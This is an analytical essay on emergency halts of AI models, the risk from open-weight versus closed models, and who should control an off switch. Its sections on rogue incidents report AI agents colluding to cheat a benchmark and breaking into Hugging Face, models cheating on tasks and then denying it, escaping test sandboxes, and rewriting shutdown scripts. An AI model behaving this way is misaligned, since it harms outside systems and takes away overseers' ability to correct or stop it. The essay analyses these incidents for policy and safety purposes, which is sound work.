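A halt could still be worthwhile even if all of this arithmetic is right. Postponing a danger by four months spares people four months of exposure to it and, more importantly, gives them time to reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks of later models from the weak ones they had. He thinks that current models are far more informative, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

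At the present lag, halting the leading laboratories would gain much less than a year or two. Amodei also says explicitly that he is proposing slower development, not a halt. But he worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet. If so, four months would be a third to two thirds of the time left to prepare.

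Anthropic has acted as though even shorter periods matter. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic chose these delays itself, without an emergency, so they show only that it expects to get useful work done in weeks.

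In the months after an emergency halt, developers and governments could:

- trace the cause of the incident, and look for copies of the system that are still running elsewhere;
- repair the monitoring and the isolated test environments that failed;
- fix the software flaws that the halted model can find, before an open-weight model can find them;
- write tests for the dangerous ability and give them to open-weight developers, who could check their next models before publishing them;
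- persuade those developers, or their governments, to hold back weights at the dangerous level.

Success at the last of these would turn a halt by a few companies into a wider one, which would give more time for all the others. Reaching that point would be easier if governments already had a way to talk. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a few months would be a short time to negotiate limits on publication from scratch, and the followers would have a commercial reason to delay while their competitors were switched off.

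Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take several years at best. A lag of four or seven months is too short to prepare for that kind of danger, and a halt would help mainly if it led to a longer-lasting agreement.

The design of the halt also affects how much researchers can learn during it. Two of the four priorities that NDTV Profit lists from Amodei's essay are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and better testing. Both require running the model. An order that ended all use would cut off distillation, but it would also leave researchers with only old records to study. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could instead withdraw a model from customers and still allow a small team to examine it on isolated machines. That would keep its outputs away from trailing developers,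 but a dangerous system would still be running.

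## The view that rogue incidents will more likely start from open-weight models

Judging a halt by the months it gains makes sense only if the emergency begins with a closed model. Some people expect it to begin with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, perhaps one that a hobbyist left running over a weekend. An authority could then shut down every frontier data center without stopping the system that did the damage.

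In a rogue AI incident, an AI system causes harm or takes unauthorized action that no person directed. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to update her website, and it breaks into the hosting company to finish sooner, the agent has gone rogue. Harm that a person directs is misuse, as when a thief tells an agent to break into a bank. The difference matters for shutting agents down. The shopkeeper will probably switch hers off as soon as she notices, even if no authority can reach her machine, whereas the thief will keep his running until the police find him.

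### Where the idea comes from

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own, described a version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, weights spread across the internet after someone publishes or steals them, or after a model copies itself out of its developer's network. Agents that nobody controls then earn money, for instance through scams, spend it on hardware, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to keep such a population small, but it did not predict that this scenario would happen.

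Publishing the weights completes the first step of that scenario, while a closed model still has to get past its developer's security. The later steps seem too hard for at least some open-weight models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, found that the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The model can help a person find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Other open-weight models may do better, since this one trailed the best of them on dangerous capabilities.

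The simpler form of the argument is that many different operators will run copies of a downloaded model, which creates many chances for something to go wrong. The model could cause trouble this way without copying itself.

### Many weak copies against fewer strong ones

For a given kind of harm, the expected number of rogue incidents in a year is roughly

N × p × q.

N is the number of copies running unsupervised, p is the chance that one of them acts harmfully during the year without anyone telling it to, and q is the chance that the action succeeds in doing that harm.

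Open-weight models are the more likely origin if this product is larger for them than for closed models, which is possible even if their q is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 times as many open-weight copies run unsupervised, and that each is twice as likely to act harmfully. Open-weight models would then make 40 times as many harmful attempts as closed models, and would cause more incidents if each attempt was more than a fortieth as likely to succeed.

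| Kind of harm | Success rate of an open-weight copy compared with a closed one | Open-weight incidents for each closed one |
|---|---|---|
| Sending fraudulent messages | the same | 40 |
| Breaking into a poorly defended network | a tenth | 4 |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | a hundredth | 0.4 |
| An attack that no open-weight model can carry out | zero | 0 |

People who think a frontier halt is enough are thinking of harms near the bottom of this table, where extra copies make little difference. Those who worry more about downloaded models think an emergency could also start with harms higher in the table, such as thousands of ordinary break-ins at once.

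Nobody has measured N. Download counts are a poor estimate of it, because many people who download a model never run it as an agent, and the strongest models are too large for most people's machines. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing the weights adds other hosts, but many of them will be companies that an authority can find. Frontier laboratories also run large numbers of agents, sometimes with little supervision, so N is well above zero for closed models too.

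The argument for a higher p is that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, give it broad permissions and leave it running unsupervised. A skeptic can reply that most people want their agents to behave. Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to its user, which increases misuse but doesn't obviously make the model more likely to act without instructions. But amateurs who fine-tune a model rarely test it for side effects, some of which could be dangerous.

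Lower capability reduces q, and this is the main reply to the argument. Clark quotes AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind on long exercises, in which a model must link many steps into a complete attack, than on narrow tasks. A rogue agent would need to carry out all of those steps without help. But q also depends on how long the agent runs before someone stops it. A laboratory that monitors its systems may stop an agent within minutes, while a lone user's agent may keep running as the user sleeps.

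People who run open-weight models at home also have no duty to report an incident. Both bills in Congress would place reporting duties on large companies, but neither would require a home user to tell anyone that a downloaded model had attacked a stranger's server. That user might fear a lawsuit and delete the logs, and other people using the same model would get no warning.

Multiplying the three factors also assumes that copies act independently, but all copies of a model share its faults, so the same failure could occur in many places within days. Copies can also cooperate, which raises each one's chance of success. Cooperation is probably easier for agents in one laboratory, which share equipment and run at the same time, than for copies on strangers' computers.

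### Closed models that acted without orders

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of rogue action. OpenAI was running agents in separate, isolated environments on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that between July 7 and 13 about 1,200 of these agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring system to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and ran from July 11 to 13, with about 700 agents taking part. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20.

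OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only within the exercise. The company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent was not trying to break things and behaved somewhat cautiously. An attack with no malicious purpose can still do a great deal of harm, and this one counts as rogue action under the definition used here because no person asked for it.

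The case supports the frontier-first view in one respect. The model that drove most of the activity was an unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody could have downloaded it, and OpenAI could have stopped it if anyone had known to order a halt.

But the models were also running with reduced safeguards. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behavior as unsafe. If that is true, much of the danger came from running a strong model without those safeguards, which anyone can do with a downloaded model. OpenAI has an interest in the claim because it sells those products, but the claim is plausible, since a filter that looks for attacks on outside systems would have had several days of attacks to detect.

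OpenAI also supervised its agents less well than the word "closed" might suggest. CyberScoop reports that the behavior behind the attack first emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and that its agents also got into other outside systems. If a company with a security team can overlook such signs for weeks, a person running an agent at home could easily miss them too. That person would also probably have a weaker model and far fewer copies of it.

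Three intrusions by Claude models support the same conclusion. Nobody had ordered them either, and Anthropic discovered them only when it reviewed its past tests.

Smaller violations are common in closed models. AISI found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes cheated by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When the testers asked afterward, the models often failed to admit it. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, 1,200 runs would produce about 150 attempts to cheat, even if the agents could not communicate with each other. Most such cheating never reaches an outside organization, but it suggests that p is far from negligible when a capable model has a hard task and an available shortcut.

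Better security may not solve this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments under current systems, and that researchers expect the problem to persist as agents become more capable. This is a reason to keep the ability to halt frontier systems, but it doesn't show that those systems are the only likely source of an emergency.

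### What open-weight models have done in tests

Kimi K3 also left a test environment in August, while Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, was testing it. The model reached the open internet, found the answers to its exercise and read them instead of solving the problem. It did not try to break into any company. Frontier ran the test itself, using free software from AISI (Insurance Journal, 2026), although some headlines linked the escape to AISI.

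Frontier blamed the absence of safeguards in a model that anyone can download. The test environment was also at fault, since OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reports that it was not properly configured. Kimi K3 did not have to hack anything to get out, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The episode is therefore decent evidence that an open-weight model will leave its assigned task for a shortcut, as OpenAI's agents did, but poor evidence of how often such a model could get past a real obstacle, or whether it would try. If the answers had been on a company's private server, Kimi K3 might have attacked the server or given up.

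Other tests examine whether a model lets someone switch it off. Concordia AI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro tasks in which a shutdown script would end its work. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without additional safeguards, and in 12 percent with them. The higher figure is the better guide to how the model might behave on a private machine. The safeguards are not fully reliable on a hosted service either. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that malicious users with enough technical knowledge can get around them, which is a risk of deliberate misuse.

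DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's study but had no right to change or veto the findings. Fangcun AI, another group in Beijing, took no money from the company and got a similar result with a different model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

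The drop to 2 percent is encouraging because a sentence of instructions is easy to add. But the sentence protects only those who include it, and with an open-weight model, each operator decides whether to do so. If a million people ran agents and nine in ten added the instruction, 100,000 people would still be running agents without it.

Some closed models also resist shutdown in tests. Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran similar tests in 2025 on 13 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It gave them math problems, then told them that the next task would shut the computer down. When the models weren't told how to respond, eight of the 13 interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert's *AI's Big Red Button Doesn't Work* (2025). When they were told to allow it, six still interfered. Grok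 4 interfered in 92.6 percent of trials under the basic instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 always allowed the shutdown unless told to avoid it. The closed models differed so widely that their average would be a poor guide to closed models in general.

Palisade's researchers think the most likely cause is a drive to finish the assigned task rather than a wish to survive. Fangcun's researchers reached a similar view of DeepSeek's model. This matters for p because customers want persistent agents, and a model built to be persistent may work around a shutdown without any hostile purpose.

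These tests are weaker evidence about an actual emergency halt, because in each of them the model could reach the shutdown mechanism. A cloud provider can end a process from outside or cut the power, and a person at home can unplug the computer. An agent can't prevent any of these by editing a script. The danger would be greater if an agent could first start a copy of itself somewhere else, but Concordia found limited ability to do this.

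Critics have also accused Palisade of exaggerating its findings and using unrealistic simulations in earlier work, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. Palisade judged in 2025 that models could not yet seriously threaten human control, partly because they struggled with work that took more than a few hours. That assessment looks dated for the best closed models, since OpenAI's agents kept up their July effort for days.

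Models also often recognize that they are being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in its shutdown tests and urged caution about the results, and Fangcun gave the same warning. According to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went within a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scene as fiction and resist a shutdown it would accept in real work, so the percentages could be too low or too high.

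### Attacks that people directed

The most alarming evidence about open-weight models in the autumn of 2026 concerns misuse. The security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda began a hacking campaign on October 17 using ARTEX, a program that lets language models operate hacking tools, which the group ran mainly on DeepSeek. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), CrowdStrike counted more than 200 target organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defense and nuclear firms.

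CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did inside nine organizations. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites about 140 compromised targets, but that figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks involving AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended.

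iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a person remained in charge of the Vapor Panda campaign throughout, giving the agents instructions in Chinese. The campaign was therefore not a rogue incident. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. He was discussing criminals and spies, however, and OpenAI's agents had hacked with close to full autonomy in July.

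The campaign does bear on q, because it shows that a model well behind the frontier can help compromise many real organizations when it has good tools and a skilled person choosing the targets. A rogue agent might find similar tools on the machine where it runs, but it would not have the skilled person. It is uncertain how much difference that makes, but Concordia's finding that V4 Pro could not complete an attack alone suggests that the difference is large.

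DeepSeek could have closed Vapor Panda's accounts if the group used its hosted service, but that might only have delayed the attackers, because ARTEX can connect to models from several providers. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition are still circulating.

Some incidents would be hard to classify as rogue behavior or misuse. If someone releases an agent with the vague goal of making money and it turns to extortion on its own initiative, the extortion is a rogue action, even if a court holds that person responsible. If the person had told it to make money by any means, legal or not, misuse would be the better description. METR's scenario could begin either way. Counting incidents correctly requires knowing what the operator asked for, and with a downloaded model that evidence may exist only on the operator's machine.

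### Who finds incidents and who reports them

All the break-ins described here that no person ordered involved closed models. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* draws the same contrast between Kimi K3 and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. There are good reasons not to conclude from this that frontier laboratories are the more likely origin of rogue incidents and that the argument about open-weight models is wrong.

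Laboratories deliberately create conditions in which rogue action is likely. They give their strongest models hacking tasks, reduce safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and run many copies at once. A restaurant owner who uses an open-weight model to answer bookings does none of this. A high rate of incidents in laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence about the risk from ordinary use of either open-weight or closed models. But it does show that frontier testing is dangerous, and an emergency could start there.

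Laboratories also keep records. Investigators of the July incident could read the more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises to understand what the agents had done. After an incident with a downloaded model, there might be no logs, no company to contact, and no sign that an AI system was involved. The victim would probably blame the break-in on a human hacker.

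The absence of known cases does not rule out dozens of small rogue incidents from open-weight models. Suppose outsiders recognize one in 20 such incidents for what they are. If 60 had happened, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that nobody had recognized any of them (0.95 to the 60th power). The absence of known cases is much better evidence that no catastrophe has started from a downloaded model, because investigators would have looked hard for the cause if a rogue agent had shut down hospitals across a country.

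The closed laboratories' reporting has gaps too. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the July attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then Hugging Face had made the break-in public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, or had kept quiet about it, OpenAI might not have found out that it was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, so their report does not cover the behavior that emerged in May.

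Chinese developers have only recently begun to invite outsiders to assess the risks of their models. Tencent, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have done so, dnoticias.pt reports. The US Treasury secretary said before a November summit that China and the United States would share their methods for testing advanced models, but neither government mentioned this in its statement afterward. Until testing is more even, differences in incident counts will partly reflect how thoroughly each model was examined.

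Usage figures give some idea of how easily an attack could go unnoticed. Fangcun says that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in the week after its October release on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. CrowdStrike estimated that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. An attack of that size would be about 1/24,000 of the week's traffic. OpenRouter and the hosts behind it could at least search that traffic if someone raised an alarm, but no one could search the activity of copies on private machines.

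After the July attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. With an open-weight model, researchers can run the same weights without asking anyone's permission. They may be able to reproduce a fault within days of hearing about it and warn the model's other users. But they would still need the operator to come forward with the transcript and the developer to open its training data.

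## The view that no one should hold a central off switch

Halting an AI system can also do harm. Some people would rather live with copies that nobody can recall than let a government or a company decide, within hours, which systems everyone else may run. They accept the lack of an off switch in exchange for open weights, and some consider it a benefit.

The view rests on two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a central switch is dangerous, because whoever controls it may use it wrongly. The other is that the switch is unnecessary, because an emergency that calls for it is unlikely or because other defenses would work as well. Let e be the chance, in a given year, of an emergency that a halt would limit, and H the harm the halt would prevent. Let w be the chance of a mistaken or abusive halt, and C the harm it would do. The switch is worth having if

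e × H > w × C.

People who call the switch dangerous think w or C is large, and people who call it unnecessary think e or H is small. Suppose a wrongful halt happened every two years on average and cost $1 billion each time. The switch would then cost $500 million a year, but it would still be worth having if it prevented a $100 billion disaster more often than once in 200 years. So someone can think the switch is very dangerous and still want one. Money is a poor measure of some harms, though, such as a government's power to disable its critics' tools.

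### The July letter on open weights

The best-known defense of open weights in 2026 is an open letter from July 24. Nvidia's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. Microsoft's version (2026) has the same title and text but a longer list, which had passed 270 names by August 3. Google, Amazon and OpenAI had signed by then, but Anthropic had not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models, and he thinks worrying about such limits is reasonable after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

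The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more people should be able to test the models society relies on.

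The letter never mentions emergency halts. It shows that many companies accept losing control over released weights, but not that they considered a halt and rejected it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backs investment in open models and also wants the government to have tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios. Many signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could raise chip sales at firms like Nvidia.

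### A single point of failure

Krikorian applies the same phrase to the June order against Anthropic, which he describes as one decision, made in an evening on verbal evidence. Such a decision can do more damage when more people depend on the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses' workflows could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and cannot afford many alternatives.

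An attacker might also gain control of the switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that such a switch would cause doomsday. That seems overstated for a switch that turns off a chatbot, but it would be more plausible if hospitals or power companies used one model for work that their staff could no longer do by hand.

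The opposite risk, that the official who holds the switch won't use it, gets less attention. Both bills in Congress would give the power to a member of the president's cabinet. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on September 14 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A cabinet secretary who agreed with him, or didn't want to contradict him, might wait too long to use the switch.

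These are good reasons to have several switches, but not to have none. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI system in one building or data center could be "trivially easy". Each developer and data center operator could keep the power to stop what runs on its own machines, without anyone being able to stop everything. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, calls a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off" in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, which reports that a fellow Republican blocked his bill in September. But a factory's emergency stop is usually within reach of whoever is nearest the machine, and that person doesn't need government approval to use it.

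Open weights spread control of the off switch furthest, because only the person running a copy can stop it. That is enough when an operator notices an accident and wants to stop it, but not when the operator is asleep or is the attacker.

### Abuse by a government or a company

The June order, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", gave critics a concrete example. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, on grounds he considers legally dubious, and the company was still fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skill. These facts don't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, and officials maintained that the danger was grave. But the government published no threshold and no technical finding, as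 Krikorian complains, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation.

A company can misuse an off switch too, and the government has worried about its own exposure. Krikorian cites a national-security memo under which no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. Civilian customers have no such protection. Axios reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues more broadly that spreading powerful AI widely guards against a future in which a handful of companies and governments control it.

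A downloaded model protects its user from both, but it doesn't protect people who depend on a closed model. Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable 5 to fall back on in June and could only move to something else. In the terms used above, open-weight models reduce C, the harm of a wrongful halt, by giving people an alternative. They do little to reduce w, since the government can still shut down a closed service as easily as before.

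The main reply is that procedure can limit abuse of a switch, but nobody can undo a release. Two of the sharpest critics of the June order agree that procedure can limit abuse. Krikorian wants a stated threshold, written reasons, independent checks and a way to contest the decision. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. He also quotes Amodei, who days before the order had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

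Congress has not yet set rules for an AI off switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in October that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Each pending bill answers these questions, but the answers conflict, for instance on whether an official must wait for an incident before acting.

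Rules may also fail. In June the government used export control law, which Congress had not written for hosted AI models, and a future government could again use whichever power has the fewest conditions. Hearings and written findings restrain officials only where courts enforce them, and many countries lack such courts. Abuse is not always reversible, since a government that disabled its opponents' tools before an election might stay in office because of it. But where courts and elections work, legislators can narrow a bad power after its first misuse, while they can't undo the release of a model's weights. The case for copies that no one can switch off is strongest for people who have more to fear from their government than from a rogue AI system.

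### What defenders lose

Security professionals objected to the June order because it took away their tools. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter that more than 80 security leaders signed over the first weekend. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the flaw Amazon had found in Fable 5 also existed in other leading models, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." By June 16 the letter had nearly 150 signatures, and Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

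Krikorian gives some idea of what was at stake. Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Claude Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97. The roughly 1,500 unpatched flaws suggest a limit to the loss, since maintainers would still have had work to do during a few weeks without the model that finds them, although a strong model can also help write patches.

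The two arguments in the security leaders' letter also weaken each other. If other models could do the same things, the order gained little safety, but defenders could also have switched to those models and lost little. The letter is a strong objection to that particular halt, but a much weaker one to halting a system that can do something no other model can. It contains no argument against halting a model that is itself carrying out attacks.

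A better case for copies outside anyone's control came a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's responders had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial services. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. With it, they needed hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. They did this without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

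Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. David Sacks, who had defended the suspension of Fable 5 in June, went further, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

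A filter stopped Hugging Face, not a halt. Providers could solve that by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic had with Mythos 5. But the June order withdrew Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, so a halt would have ended vetted access but left a local copy usable. However, GLM-5.2 was useful because it ran locally and answered the questions, and it would have been just as useful in July if someone had been able to switch it off but hadn't. Defenders benefit from open weights mostly because they can run and modify a model themselves. Today that also means no one can halt the model, because nobody has a reliable way to give defenders that control while keeping an off switch.

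Attackers can use the same released models as defenders. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible weapons uses, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and a dispute over whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers move faster than defenders, for example when a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

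Both can be right about different victims. When a large cloud company fixes a flaw in its own service, it protects every customer at once, and Delangue's arithmetic holds. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may take months to install a fix that already exists. Krikorian argues that openness has favored defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated, but that describes Firefox better than a hospital. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* partly supports each side. It holds that AI gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, but only "a limited window" to do so. Publishing the weights of stronger models before the slow defenders have caught up would use up some of that time.

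### Services that keep running and models that outsiders can inspect

If a halt took a hosted model offline, a company with a downloaded model could keep answering customers and processing orders, provided it had already prepared its software and staff to use the substitute. A bank that loses a frontier model for three weeks can probably get by with an open-weight model from last year, so the need for a backup is a good argument for having some capable open-weight models, but not for publishing every new one. If the open-weight model itself caused the emergency, the inability to switch it off would make the emergency harder to stop.

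The other benefit the July letter stresses is that outsiders can inspect open models. SaferAI could measure GLM-5.2's refusals without Z.ai's cooperation, which mattered because Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model and did not answer reporters' questions. Outsiders can also test closed models, though less thoroughly. Far.ai, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once a fault is found, Google can fix Gemini for everyone, while Z.ai cannot make people replace the copies of GLM-5.2 they have downloaded.

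### Whether anyone needs the switch

Another objection to an off switch is that it would be useless, as Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues. In his account, as published in the Arizona Daily Star, an AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its memory and instructions. A harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If it loses its connection to OpenAI, it can switch to Anthropic, then to Google or Amazon, and finally to a Chinese model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

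His argument is sound against a switch that covers only one company. An order to every leading developer would work better, because an agent that needs frontier skill could not continue the hardest parts of its work with a weaker model. Stopping some agents, or making them less capable, would also help, even if the order might not stop them all. The argument becomes circular when people use it to defend open release. A switch would fail partly because agents could fall back on models nobody can turn off, and each new release of strong weights gives them a better fallback.

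The July signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for fraud and ordinary hacking, where the early cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them what to fix. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, it would delay protections until after the first attack. Anyone who thinks a switch is unnecessary needs a reason to expect that such an attack won't happen, or that defenders could stop it while the models keep running. Neither Delangue's confidence in defense nor the good record of past models is enough to support either expectation.

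Someone can accept that a central switch is dangerous without claiming that nobody will ever need one. According to Axios, Altman wants to keep the advantages of openness and build an emergency brake for the frontier. For models well below the frontier, e × H may be small enough that the risk of someone abusing the switch outweighs it, which would make it better not to have one. For the strongest systems, the opposite could be true. This compromise works only as long as the models people can download stay much weaker than the ones that need a brake.

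## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They score an open-weight model, find the first closed model that reached the same score, and count the time between the two release dates.

### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. In the table that Epoch AI published, GPT-5 reached 150.0 on August 7, 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, so it trailed by eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed on April 20 with 151.6, which is above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, so it trailed by five months.

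A gain of 1.7 points therefore shortened the lag by three months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, its lag would have been under five months. No benchmark is accurate to a tenth of a point, so the measured lag depends heavily on how researchers treat near-ties.

The gap in points can also change while the lag in months stays almost the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the leading closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points while the lag grew by only three days. If neither side then released anything for three months, the lag would grow by three months and the gap would stay at 7.8 points.

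For the same reason, the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released. If no better open-weight model appeared after Kimi K2.6, the lag had grown to more than six months by May 28. The average lag over all days is longer than the release-day lag by about half the usual time between leading open-weight releases, or about one month if a new leader appears every two months.

### General capability

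In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch plotted the best closed and open-weight scores to date and averaged the time between the two lines. The gap in scores averaged seven points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The gap varied widely over the almost three years that the average covers. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. For seven weeks in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

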